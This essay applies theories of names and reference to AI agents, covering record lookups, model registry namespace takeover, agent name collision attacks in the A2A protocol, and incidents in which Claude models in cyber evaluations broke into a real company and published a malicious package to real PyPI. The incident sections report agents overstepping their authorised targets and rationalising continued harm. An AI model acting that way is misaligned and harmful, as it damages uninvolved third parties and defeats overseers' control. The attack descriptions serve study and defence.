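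The proof also covers situations that are nearly the same. If what the agent reads differs between them in at most 5% of cases, how often it acts can differ by at most five percentage points. The agent can exceed this limit only if it gets new information, for example from a better search tool or an answer from the user.

The experiments support this. Zhao and colleagues added a line to the system prompt telling agents not to choose for the user when a description fits more than one record. When the search gave a count of two, this line cut the earlier agents' average rate of acting from 54% to 9%. When the search returned only the first match, each agent's rate of acting with two matching records stayed within nine percentage points of its rate with one. The line also made 16 of the 36 agents reluctant to act in general. They acted in at most a quarter of runs even when the search showed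 that only one record matched.

When given a note that other reservations might match, the newest models mostly stopped and asked. They did so just as often when there was only one reservation, since the note was the same in both cases. Without the note, they had little reason to ask, because the tool had the same description as the search that listed every match. An agent that believed the description would take one result to mean there was only one reservation. Zhao and colleagues accept that this condition tests the tool more than the agent.

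### Two customers with the same name

To test the effect of this in a longer conversation, Zhao and colleagues modified tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service requests. In the retail part, agents can look up a customer by name and zip code, and the lookup returns the first match. No two customers in the original data share both, so the benchmark couldn't reveal a problem. For each of 87 tasks, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the one making the request, but a different street, payment methods and orders. Thirteen earlier agents ran the tasks, with another model playing the customer.

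When the namesake came first in the database, the agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The agent typically opened the namesake's profile, told the customer it had found their account, and canceled or altered an order there. In more than nine in ten conversations, it also revealed some of the namesake's data, such as an order number or email address. When the requester came first, the agents did neither. Because this lookup gave no count, even Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which had always opened the second record when a count pointed to one, changed the wrong account in 18 of 80 conversations.

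The researchers then compared other lookups. The next table gives percentages of conversations between the 13 earlier agents and a simulated customer who knew their own street address. Where the order of the two customers could affect the result, the figures average both orders, so the benchmark's own lookup does better here than when the namesake always came first.

| Lookup | Wrong account changed | Namesake's data revealed | Task completed |
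|---|---|---|---|
| First match only | 12.9 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
| Every match | 4.2 | 30.1 | 54.9 |
| Every match, with part of each street address hidden | 0.9 | 7.6 | 64.5 |
| Street check | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.5 |
| No namesake in the database | – | – | 66.0 |

Returning every match prevented most of the wrong changes, but the agents often read both profiles to tell them apart and then repeated details from the wrong one. Hiding part of each address largely stopped this. But the agents still read out the visible street names so the customer could choose, which revealed where the namesake lived in nearly two thirds of eligible conversations. The table doesn't count a street name alone as revealed data.

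*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) suggests that agents querying company databases should remove the records a user may not see before showing any candidates. If one match remains, the system should accept it. If several remain, it should ask the user which one they mean, and if none remain, it should stop. This suits an employee who has already logged in. It doesn't help when a shop's agent hasn't yet identified the customer, because the system can't know which records that customer may see.

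The street check avoids the problem by withholding both records. If two customers match, the lookup returns an error saying that it needs a street address. The agent asks for the address and repeats the lookup with it, which returns an account only if exactly one matches. The agent never sees the namesake's record, so a truthful customer who knows their street can't end up in the wrong account. The zeros in the table follow from this design, so the more informative result is that the extra question barely reduced task completion. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from telling the agent which detail to ask for and how much came from withholding the records.

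The exact fault in tau-bench's lookup may be uncommon elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools and found only four that clearly returned just the first of several possible matches, three of them in benchmarks. About two in five of the non-benchmark tools that limited their results didn't indicate when more records existed, but nearly all of these returned at least ten records, enough to show two people with the same name. The researchers chose the tools by hand and used models to classify them, so the survey can't show how often agents in use encounter such a lookup. In most of the tools that gave no indication, the underlying service had reported that more records existed but the tool's code had dropped that information, so developers could often restore the warning without changing the service.

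### A description as a check

A model that writes a package name from memory uses a description in place of a lookup. In the street check, the lookup finds the candidates and a further description tests them. The customer's street is evidence about which account she means, but it doesn't make the account hers. If she had moved without telling the shop, her new street would match neither record, but the account she had opened would still be hers. One can therefore accept the street as evidence without accepting descriptivism.

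A description works as a check only if it tells the candidates apart. The customer's name and zip code could not distinguish the two accounts, so asking about them again would not have helped. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol sometimes questioned whether they had the right account and then changed the wrong one anyway. In the 14 such cases that Zhao and colleagues examined, the customer's answer never singled out the account the agent changed. In ten, the reply could not have distinguished the two accounts, and in the other four, the customer told the agent to continue with an account it had already called verified.

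The description also has to come from the user, not from the record it is meant to test. Although the simulated customers' instructions included no email address, they often picked one when an agent read out the email addresses on both accounts and asked which was right. This looked like confirmation, but the customer had only repeated what the agent had just said. In the street check, the agent asks for the street address before showing any record, so an honest customer has to supply it from their own knowledge. The check doesn't protect against a dishonest customer who knows where the namesake lives, so Zhao and colleagues say a real shop would also need to authenticate its customers.

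## Can a lookup lead to something other than what was named?

An agent can search correctly, find exactly one match and still act on the wrong thing, because names can be reassigned. A resolver returns whatever has the name at the time of the lookup, but under the causal theory of names, the name refers to the thing that first received it. These are the same thing until the name is reassigned. After that they differ, and the resolver's answer is sometimes the right one.

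### Madagascar

In 1973 Gareth Evans used the name "Madagascar" to argue against the causal theory. According to a nineteenth-century history of place names, the name once referred to part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo transferred it to the island after misunderstanding a report from Malay or Arab sailors. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson 2022) uses a simplified version of the story, in which Polo intends to use the name as the sailors did and everyone who learns it from his book has a similar intention. Each step meets Kripke's condition for passing on a name, so the causal theory implies that people who say "Madagascar" today are talking about the mainland, when they are plainly talking about the island.

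The real history is messier, and Burgess (2014) suggests in *Madagascar revisited* that the decisive change came in the sixteenth century, long after Polo. But the objection doesn't depend on the details. Evans also imagined somebody accidentally swapping two babies just after their mothers had named them. The man everybody later calls Jack has that name only because a woman gave it to a different baby. Unlike the person who names an aardvark "Napoleon", nobody in these cases intended to change what the name referred to.

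Evans concluded that a name refers to the main source of the information its users associate with it. Noonan, in *The Problem of Reference Change*, retells the story Evans used to explain this. A young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there as a hermit, some older villagers mistake him for Turnip, and the name spreads. If the older villagers learned the truth, they would say that the hermit wasn't Turnip, so when they use the name, it still refers to the young man. But if, after they have died, the remaining villagers know the name only as the hermit's and see no reason to give it up, it has become the hermit's name.

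Noonan objects that a descriptivist could use the same reactions to decide which of the villagers' descriptions counts most, so Evans's theory doesn't clearly differ from causal descriptivism. If so, both sides can test whether a name has changed its bearer as Evans does, by asking what its users would say if they knew the whole story.

### How the causal theory can allow for change

Kripke answered Evans's objection in a conference discussion published in 1974. A speaker can intend both to use a name in the usual way and to talk about something in view, as did the men who took Smith for Jones. Kripke suggested that if a whole community keeps making the same mistake, the intention to talk about the thing in view becomes a habit and overrides the intention to use the name in the usual way. It is then wrong to trace the name back past that point, though he admitted that this account was vague.

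Noonan asks why "Gödel" wouldn't change its reference as "Madagascar" did. In Kripke's story, people who have heard only that Gödel proved the theorem intend to talk about whoever proved it, and that was Schmidt. Burgess answers that later users of "Madagascar" were acquainted with the island, directly or through others, while the speaker in the Gödel story has no such connection to Schmidt. Noonan replies that a description can fix what a new name refers to, as with "Neptune", so a description should also be able to give an old name a new bearer. He thinks "Gödel" still refers to Gödel because speakers wish to use the name as others do, a wish that descriptivists can include in their descriptions.

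Devitt's idea that a name has many groundings gives a more definite answer. Michaelson supposes that the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias sighted the island in about 1500, took it for the Madagascar on his map and called it by that name. On Devitt's account, this would have been one new grounding in the island, and the name would have kept referring to the mainland until there were enough such groundings. Michaelson compares deciding how many are enough, given all the old uses, to weighing descriptions against each other in Searle's theory. The account also implies that the crew could have spent months on the island, using "Madagascar" to organise their work, while saying false things about the mainland.

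Michaelson's own solution treats each use of a name as an event. Some facts about an event depend on what happens afterwards. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" were the first instance of scat only because other singers followed him. Similarly, Dias's remark counts as an unintentional naming act because it began a practice of using "Madagascar" for the island. If his crew had corrected him the next day, it would have been an ordinary mistake. Michaelson prefers to say that the remark belonged to both the old practice and the new one, and had a referent relative to each. This avoids weighing one use against another, but people may have to wait a long time to learn what a name referred to.

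In *The links of causal chains*, Kamp (2022) replaces the single chain between a speaker and the original naming with a network. In this account, everyone who can use a name has a mental representation of its bearer, labelled with that name. Whenever a hearer interprets someone's use of the name, the hearer's representation gains a dated link to the speaker's, even if the hearer already knew the name. Many chains may therefore connect one speaker to the original naming.

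Misunderstandings create faulty links. Suppose a woman mentions her friend Julia and the listener thinks of another Julia. The new link joins representations of two different people, and the listener may now attach facts about one to the other. Kamp calls such links deficient and leaves them out of his formal account, so he doesn't explain how "Madagascar" came to refer to something else. But such a change might begin with many deficient links that all lead to the same wrong thing.

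Kamp also describes names that survived only in one rediscovered text. All chains linking present speakers to the bearer of such a name pass through that text, so the connection is precarious however many people use the name. Registry users are in a similar position. Speakers change a name's bearer gradually, through many separate uses, but a single edit to a registry entry changes what every later lookup returns, even though the people who use the name still mean what they meant before.

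### Who decides what a web address refers to?

Designers of the Web also disagreed about what a name refers to. A web address, or URI, usually leads a browser to a page, but people also use URIs in data to name things that no computer can deliver, such as the Eiffel Tower. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the Web, held that a URI identifies one thing and that the URI's owner decides which. Patrick Hayes, a logician who worked on the rules for interpreting such data, held that only descriptions can convey what a URI refers to, and that descriptions always leave some ambiguity.

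Harry Halpin analysed the dispute in his doctoral thesis, *Sense and Reference on the Web*. He compared Berners-Lee's position to the causal theory and Hayes's to descriptivism, but preferred a view derived from Wittgenstein. On that view, URIs belong to a public language and get their meaning from how people use them. *In Defense of Ambiguity*, which Halpin wrote with Hayes, distinguishes access from reference. A URI gives access to whatever a server sends back, but it may refer to something else, and a lookup can establish only what the URI gives access to.

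The owner's decision is like a naming act, except that ownership can pass to someone else. Suppose a museum names a painting with a URI on its own domain, then lets the domain lapse, and a casino buys the domain. If the current owner decides what a URI refers to, the URI in every old catalogue now refers to whatever the casino chooses. Evans's test gives a more sensible result, because the cataloguers would say that they had written about the painting and that the link had since broken.

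### When an account name changes hands

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models. Programs can download a model by giving the name of the account that published it and the model's own name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when someone deletes an account, its name becomes available again. Anyone can then register it and upload a different model under the old name, and programs that still request that name will get the new model.

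They illustrate this with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model "DentalAI/toothfAIry" finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that download the model fail, which gives their developers a chance to notice. Suppose instead that another company buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. But if a stranger then registers "DentalAI" and uploads a model called "toothfAIry", the old name leads to the stranger's model, which takes precedence over the redirect. Until then, the old name leads to the model that first had it, as it should under the causal theory. The programs get no error in either case.

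Saraf and Balassiano found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which offer many models from Hugging Face, still listed models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered some of the deleted account names, uploaded models that contained their own code, and gained access to the machines on which the services ran them. They then removed the code. Google now checks daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects containing names that anyone could register, though this doesn't show how many of those projects have been attacked.

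Unlike an invented package name, "DentalAI/toothfAIry" had an earlier bearer, a model that people had tested and chosen. If its users learned about the stranger, they would say they had been running the wrong model. The name still refers to the original by Evans's test, and nearly all its groundings, in Devitt's sense, are in the original too. Michaelson's account allows that the stranger's upload could turn out to be an unintentional naming act if people went on using the name for the new model, but a developer has to decide whether to run the files before that is known.

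### When the provider changes the model

Even when a name keeps the same owner, the owner can change what it refers to. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace the model's weights, hidden instructions or safety filters without changing the name that customers use. In April 2025, users of OpenAI's GPT-4o noticed that an update had made it unusually agreeable, and the company withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the model was called GPT-4o throughout. Researchers who had evaluated it a few days earlier couldn't tell from the name whether their results still applied.

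Ristea and Mavroudis define the property that such a name lacks. Let r(i; c) be the configuration that an identifier i leads to in situation c, where situations can differ in time, place or user. The identifier is stable over a set of situations C if

r(i; c) is the same for every c in C.

A name may refer to the same thing for a week but not for a year, or within one country but not across two. A safety finding needs a name that keeps referring to the same thing wherever and for as long as people intend to rely on the finding.

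To see whether OpenAI's own metadata could show changes behind a model name, researchers sent one fixed prompt to six model names, 11,600 times each, between March and May 2026. Each response included a code that OpenAI described as identifying the configuration that produced it. Requests to the undated name "gpt-4.1" returned 223 different codes. Dated names are supposed to stand for fixed versions, but even the most stable of them returned 37 codes, the most common of which appeared in only 18.8% of its responses.

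These figures show that an evaluator can't use the code to check whether today's system is the one they tested. They don't show that the models themselves kept changing, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the code means, and a different code might reflect only different hardware or serving software.

Evans's test also gives a different result here from the one for the dental model. If told about the April 2025 update, most users would say that GPT-4o had changed, not that they had stopped using it. The name seems to refer to a product that remains the same product through its updates. But an evaluation concerns the system as it was on a particular day, which the product's name never identified, so the mistake is using the name for something narrower than the product.

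### Two agents with the same display name

In the cases so far, one name leads to different things at different times. Two things can also share a name at the same time, and software may choose between them without notifying anyone. *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kumar, 2026) studies this in programs that use A2A, a protocol for sending tasks between agents. Each agent publishes a card describing itself, which includes a name for people to read. The protocol doesn't require these names to be unique, and the card contains no permanent identifier.

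Suppose a company connects its software to a trusted agent called "payments", and later admits a partner's agent. An attacker who controls the partner's agent can change the name on its card to "payments" too. The company's software already has a different network address for each agent. But if it files them under the names on their cards, a task meant for the trusted agent can go to the partner's agent. The attacker doesn't have to break into the trusted agent or steal its keys.

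Kumar traced what seven open-source implementations do in this situation and tested each in isolation:

| Implementation | What the card's name becomes | Result when two names match |
|---|---|---|
| Google ADK for Python | Local name of the agent | First match used, with a warning |
| Google ADK for TypeScript | Local name of the agent | First match used |
| BeeAI Framework | Name of a tool for handing over tasks | First match used |
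| UiPath LangChain | Name of a tool for calling the agent | Later agent replaces earlier one |
| Mozilla Any-Agent | Name of a tool for calling the agent | Later agent kept |
| AutoDev | Label for the stored connection | Later agent replaces earlier one |
| Solace Agent Mesh | Registry entry, message topic and queue | Both agents share one route |

In the first six, a request addressed to the trusted agent selected the attacker's connection instead. The attacker has to get into the position the system favours, which is first in some systems and last in others. In Solace, the message queue's settings determine whether the attacker's agent receives the message, waits in reserve or only blocks delivery.

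The attacker's agent can read and answer the diverted request, but Kumar found no case among the first six in which the request carried a credential belonging only to the trusted agent. For the Google results, Kumar gave the agents matching local names by hand. Google's code can copy such names from cards, but the study didn't show that an outsider could get the necessary record into a real project. Kumar chose the seven implementations rather than sampling them at random, so they can't be used to estimate how common the fault is.

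Other software handles the same protocol safely, so the protocol can't be the whole cause. Two Microsoft frameworks and the Strands SDK reject duplicate names, as do Google's own kits for Java and Go, which use names that the developer sets. A library called python-a2a adds a suffix to the later name, which prevents a silent replacement, though Kumar warns that such names may not stay the same. Agno sends tasks using an identifier controlled by the operator instead of the display name.

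Kumar's principle is that the identity a host admits at enrolment must stay bound to the target it finally contacts. Enrolment works like a naming act, in which the operator connects an agent at a known address to the host. The faulty programs discard that connection and rely on the name each agent gives itself. When two agents share a name, reversing the search order would only change which one gets the task, and a warning doesn't help if the program sends the task anyway. Kumar recommends keeping display names for people to read and sending tasks by the enrolled identifier. If a host must accept names, it should refuse any that match, including those that match only after it standardises capitals and punctuation.

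### Permanent identifiers and signatures

A permanent identifier stays with one thing even when that thing's address or display name changes. Digital object identifiers (DOIs) do this for documents. A central registry records where each document is, and publishers update the record when a document moves. Ristea and Mavroudis note that a DOI's permanence depends on social and contractual commitments, since nothing in the identifier prevents someone from redirecting it.

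Rodriguez proposes agent identifiers that combine an organisation's domain, a phrase for what the agent does, and a long unique code. Only the directory entry changes when an agent moves to another server, but an agent given a different kind of job needs a new identifier, so the description is part of the agent's identity. This is close to descriptivism, although the unique code still distinguishes two agents with the same job.

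An impostor can copy an agent's identifier, even if every agent is required to have one. Rodriguez therefore has the organisation sign a statement that links the agent to its identifier. The organisation signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. An impostor who copies the identifier can't produce a valid signature. However, the organisation publishes its public keys on its domain. If it let the domain lapse, a new owner could publish different keys there, so the signature is reliable only while the organisation keeps the domain.

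*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer et al., 2025) reports that Maven Central, a registry for Java packages, requires a signature on every package. A signature shows who approved a file. It would expose a stranger who had taken over an abandoned account name, if users had a record of the former owner's key and noticed that the key had changed. It wouldn't reveal a change made by the rightful owner, who would sign the new version too.

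### A description that only one file fits

A content hash identifies the file itself. A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string. With the widely used function SHA-256, the string has 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. For two files that contain only five letters each, the hashes begin as follows:

- hello → 2cf24dba5fb0a30e…
- Hello → 185f8db32271fe25…

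Suppose a developer has tested a file containing "hello" and recorded its hash. An agent that downloads the file later computes the hash again and compares the two. If somebody has changed the contents to "Hello", the capital letter changes the whole hash, so the agent can refuse the file whatever its name or address.

In practice, only one file matches a recorded hash. There are 16⁶⁴ possible hashes, or about 10⁷⁷, and more possible files than that, so some files must share a hash. But the chance that any particular other file has the recorded hash is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and there is no known practical way to construct one that does.

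Git, the system that stores the models on Hugging Face, identifies each saved version by a hash of its contents. Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to request a model by that hash as well as by name. If a stranger takes over the account and uploads something else, the requested version won't be there and the download will fail. If the stranger has copied the original version exactly, the developer will get the same files as before.

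Identifying a file by its hash supports descriptivism. "The file whose SHA-256 hash is 2cf24dba…" is a description, and it picks out a file by its contents, regardless of how anyone came to talk about it. The usual objections to descriptivism have little force here. The description is specific enough to single out a file, unlike "a physicist or something", and no other file can turn out to fit it better, the way Schmidt turns out to fit the description associated with "Gödel" in Kripke's example.

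Other descriptions of software are easier to fake than a hash. Outsiders can't compute the hash of a model that runs on a company's servers, so Ristea and Mavroudis consider identifying it by its answers to a set of test questions. They warn that a provider who knew the questions could adjust a different system to give the same answers. They also suggest special hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the configuration that produced it. This would give outsiders something close to a hash, but the provider would have to install the hardware and run it honestly.

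The causal theorist can reply that a hash such as 2cf24dba… is useful to an agent only if it came from someone who had the right file and computed the hash from it. An attacker can compute the hash of a malicious file and publish it on a page that the agent reads. If the agent then downloads that file, it will match the hash exactly. A hash also can't follow anything that changes, so a developer who wants next month's security fix has to get a new hash from someone. A person, such as Alex Chen, doesn't have a hash at all.

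## Which company was meant when a fictional target shared its name with a real one?

AI companies test how well a new model can break into computers before they release it. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a secret piece of information, the flag, on another machine. In one such exercise in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. Irregular, an outside firm that builds tests for Anthropic, had set up machines to serve as the fictional company's systems. But a real company had nearly the same name, and the model broke into the real company's systems.

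The model found a working website that belonged to a company of that name. No outsider had redirected the name, and the model had not made up the address. The case therefore tests whether a successful lookup is enough for an agent to reach what a request refers to.

### The July and September accounts

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes an exercise in which the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines online. In four runs, the model got into the real company's systems, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four. In two of them it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise,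 and the fact that the company was real did not make it stop in any run. Anthropic judged this and two other incidents to be closer to an operational failure in how people had set up the tests than to a failure of the models' alignment.

In September, Anthropic published a longer analysis that changed both the account of what happened and the conclusion. The July report had mentioned that the model had difficulty reaching its simulated target, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the model went online after failing to reach the target. According to the September analysis, the model did reach the simulated target and worked on it for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the company and came across the real company with the same name. In the run that Anthropic studied most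 closely, the model downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account before it lost access.

Anthropic also withdrew its earlier confidence about what the models had believed, which had rested only on what the models wrote. It now faulted them for recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even where this could do harm, and for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The September analysis added a fourth incident that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

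In the corrected order of events, Opus 4.7 first found what the name referred to in the exercise. It later made the mistake of assuming that something else belonged to the same company.

### One spelling, two names

Kripke's aardvark Napoleon helps explain the mistake. If Kripke says that Napoleon is asleep, a historian can't correct him by pointing out that Napoleon died in 1821, because the aardvark and the emperor have different names that happen to be spelled the same. The emperor's own name can be spelled "Napoléon" or "Napoleon". So spelling alone doesn't settle whether two people are using the same name.

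Irregular gave the company's name to a simulated system, and the agent got the name from the exercise, so on the causal theory the agent's use of it referred to whatever Irregular had named. The real company got its name from its founders, who had nothing to do with the exercise. This holds whether someone at Irregular had heard of the real company, as in the aardvark case, or the match was a coincidence, as with the stranger who happens to be called "Buguhajorishka" in Koch's example.

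The internet's name system had an entry for the real company's domain and none for the fictional company Irregular had invented. When the agent looked up the name from the exercise on the internet, it was in effect looking up a different name that looked the same. The name system correctly led to the company that had registered the domain. Saltzer described this fault in 1978, in which a system interprets a name in the wrong context without anyone noticing.

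Someone with the full record could trace the agent's path from the name in the exercise to the real company's server. A lookup chain can therefore be traceable and still lead to the wrong object if one of its steps switches from one naming practice to another. To be sound, the chain must also use a resolver that records what the namer assigned the name to. In this case, that resolver was the exercise's own network.

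A causal theorist can say that the name referred to something even though the fictional company didn't exist, because Irregular attached the name to actual machines, which the model attacked. Even if the name was empty, like "Santa Claus", the real company played no part in how the name came into use.

Descriptivists have more trouble with this. Suppose the name stood for "the company with this name that runs an online service with users and chats". The fictional company doesn't exist, so it can't fit that description, but the real one apparently does. The exercise would then have been about the real company from the start, even though the people who wrote it didn't know that. Kripke rejected the same kind of conclusion about unicorns.

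A descriptivist can reply that the description was incomplete. The prompt described the environment as a simulation, so the full description was something like "the company of this name in this simulation", which excludes the real one. Both theories then imply that the target was the simulated company, although the agent used a shorter description.

### Reachable, and called that

Anthropic found that the model repeatedly reasoned that the website was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise's network and shared the target's name. The agent therefore relied on both a lookup and a description. It searched for whatever else belonged to the company, the name system led it to a website, and it accepted that website because it matched the description of a reachable site with the target's name.

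This description was useless as a check. Anything the agent found by searching for the name would have that name, and anything it had opened was reachable. The real company and the simulated one also shared the name, and the agent could reach both, so the description didn't tell them apart. A shop that asks a customer for her street has a better check, because the other customer with her name has a different street on file.

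If the network had been sealed, as the prompt implied, being able to reach a system would have been good evidence that it was part of the exercise, because the agent could have reached only what the organisers put there. Once the agent recognised a real company's website, one explanation was that the prompt was wrong and the network was open. But when researchers asked Opus 4.7 what the system was, it gave the highest average probability, 47%, to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers. It gave 27% to something built for the exercise and 25% to the correct answer, a real company with no connection to the exercise.

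Earlier runs may have made an arrangement seem more likely. The model found accounts in the real company's system with addresses such as "ctf@example.com", where "ctf" is short for capture the flag. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them. Late in the run, the model speculated that the exercise's creator had added one of the users as the flag. "Madagascar" came to name a different place because people repeated a mistake. The company's name didn't change its reference in this way, because each run got the name from the exercise and not from another run, though one run's mistake could still leave evidence that misled the next.

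The shared name can't be the whole explanation, because two other models attacked unrelated systems when no shared name was involved. An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down after 24 hours. It searched nearby network addresses, assumed the machines there were targets meant for other competitors, and broke into one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then attacked a stranger's machine that it believed was part of the exercise.

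A company's name had the opposite effect on the research model, which recognised it as a real company's, declared the company out of scope and stopped. This was partly luck, since the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns when Anthropic restarted it from that point. The rate fell to zero when researchers changed the name or other identifying details to look fictitious.

### Identity and permission

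Anthropic tested how Opus 4.7 interpreted the website by cutting the record of the run at various points, inserting a question and letting the model answer. The model said yes 89% of the time when asked whether the company was a real operating company, and 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the system. In all other cases it was unsure.

These answers are compatible, because a real company can agree to take part in an exercise, so the 89% doesn't show that the model knew it had the wrong company. The question about what the system was comes closer to testing that. On average, the model gave a 74% probability that the website was part of the exercise in some way, which is close to the share of answers that claimed authorisation. The model may have inferred that it was authorised from its belief that the website was part of the exercise. In one answer it put the probability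 that it was authorised at 95%, arguing that taking part in an exercise with a pre-defined target was the authorisation. That argument would have been reasonable if the website had been the target.

When researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it did not. The second question is strongly leading, and Anthropic found that wording affected the replies, so the model's unprompted reasoning is better evidence. In reruns of key moments, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

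Anthropic also edited what the model saw before it acted and reran the model from that point. The table shows the percentage of reruns in which the model engaged the real system. The more aggressive actions include changing data and trying to get past a login.

| What researchers added | Read pages or data only | More aggressive actions | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9 | 20.8 | 69 |
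| Domain record showing a business several years old | 50.0 | 16.7 | 67 |
| Notice from the real system forbidding access | 20.8 | 2.1 | 23 |
| Operator's note forbidding access | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As Anthropic had expected, the domain record made almost no difference, because the model already accepted that the company was real. But the record didn't show whether this company was the exercise's intended target, since a real firm that had agreed to take part would have an old domain record too. Researchers could have tested identity separately by telling the model, without mentioning permission, that the fictional company had no connection with the website's owner, but none of the four conditions included this.

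Forbidding access worked much better. The model may simply have obeyed, or it may have inferred that an off-limits system couldn't be its target. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show why the operator's note worked better than the notice. The note was more forceful, but it also came in the user's turn, while the notice was part of the output of the system under attack.

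A prohibition can therefore protect the real company while the agent still misunderstands the name. Even if the real company had agreed to let the model in, so that it did nothing forbidden, the model would still have been searching the wrong company's data for the flag.

Other models' responses also suggest that knowing the company was real was not enough to make a model hold back. Anthropic restarted several models from the point where Opus 4.7 first found the website and looked at their next step. Opus 4.7 held back in about 17% of reruns, Claude Opus 5 in just under half, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 82%. Yet when asked, nearly every model acknowledged at or close to 100% of the time that the system was real. These reruns covered only one step and began with another model's actions, so they are a poor guide to how the newer models would behave in a whole exercise.

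### A real registry that the model called simulated

Claude Mythos 5 made a different mistake in another of Irregular's exercises. The exercise included a document with instructions for a fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI. The model registered the name and published a malicious package under it so that the fictional company's machines would install it.

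But the PyPI it used was real. Anthropic reports that 15 outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, less than an hour after it appeared. All 15 probably belonged to security companies that check new packages. One of the systems leaked login details, which the model used to get into that company's database. Throughout the run, the model generally described PyPI and the rest of the internet as a simulation in its reasoning.

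If the model thought it was using a fake registry, one might wonder whether its words were about the real one. Hilary Putnam discussed a related case in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He imagined a brain that has always lived in a vat, where a computer feeds it the signals it would receive if it had a body and lived among trees. The brain has experiences just like ours and uses "tree" as we do. Putnam argued that its word still doesn't refer to trees, because no tree has ever had anything to do with its use of the word. The word might instead refer to something in the computer's program. For the same reason, the brain's word "vat" doesn't refer to real vats, so it can't truly say that it is a brain in a vat. As with Twin Earth, reference depends on what a speaker's words are connected to, which the speaker may not be able to tell from experience.

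Mythos 5 was in the opposite situation to the brain, which has only a simulation and takes it for the world. The model was connected to the real internet and called it a simulation. It had learned the word "PyPI" from text written by people who used the real registry, and the replies it was describing came from that registry's servers. So when it wrote that PyPI was simulated, it said something false about the real PyPI, just as people in Kripke's story have a false belief about Gödel.

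The phrase "this simulation's PyPI" is a little harder, because no such thing existed. But Donnellan's guest can refer to a man with water in his glass as "the man with the champagne", and the model could likewise use a false description to refer to the registry it was dealing with.

Putnam's argument concerns the model's words. The network alone determined where the package went, whatever the words meant. If the exercise had contained a sealed copy of PyPI, as the model supposed, the model's commands would have reached the copy, but the name "PyPI" that it had learned in training would still have referred to the real registry. In the actual incident, the name referred to the real registry and the commands reached it.

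Both models kept assuming that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 did so by supposing that a real company was taking part, and Mythos 5 by supposing that the internet was fake.

### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

Anthropic wrote in July that the model believed the registry was part of the simulation. Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026.

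By September, Anthropic had reasons to doubt that this belief was entirely sincere. Researchers showed other copies of the model each tool result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning only three times, in about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, though it may have read it differently after hours of work on the task.

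Its answers about possible harm also depended on when and how researchers asked. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems, but by the time it published, almost none did. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% when they didn't. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it reverted to certainty that its actions were harmless in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when asked why it was continuing, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less.

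If the belief had been guiding the model, evidence against it should have changed what the model did. Researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which it remarked that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the signs. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of reruns. Its response to that statement suggests that it wasn't wholly indifferent to whether the target was real.

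Researchers also used a tool that turns a model's internal states into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning, the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. The tool's output can be made up, and Anthropic treats this result as weak. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

Training may explain part of this more innocently. Many of the environments Anthropic trains its models in are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right during training. On the real internet, the same habit could lead it to sincerely believe, without good grounds, that it is in a simulation.

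On the causal theory, whether the model was lying or honestly mistaken doesn't affect what "PyPI" referred to, because either way its claim was about the real registry. On classical descriptivism, the referent depends on what the model believed. If it sincerely associated the name with a fake registry built for the exercise, the name referred to nothing, but if it knew the registry was real, the name referred to the real PyPI. Anthropic's researchers couldn't settle what the model believed, though it was clearly describing the real registry. A causal descriptivist avoids this problem by using a description such as "the registry that my use of this name comes from".

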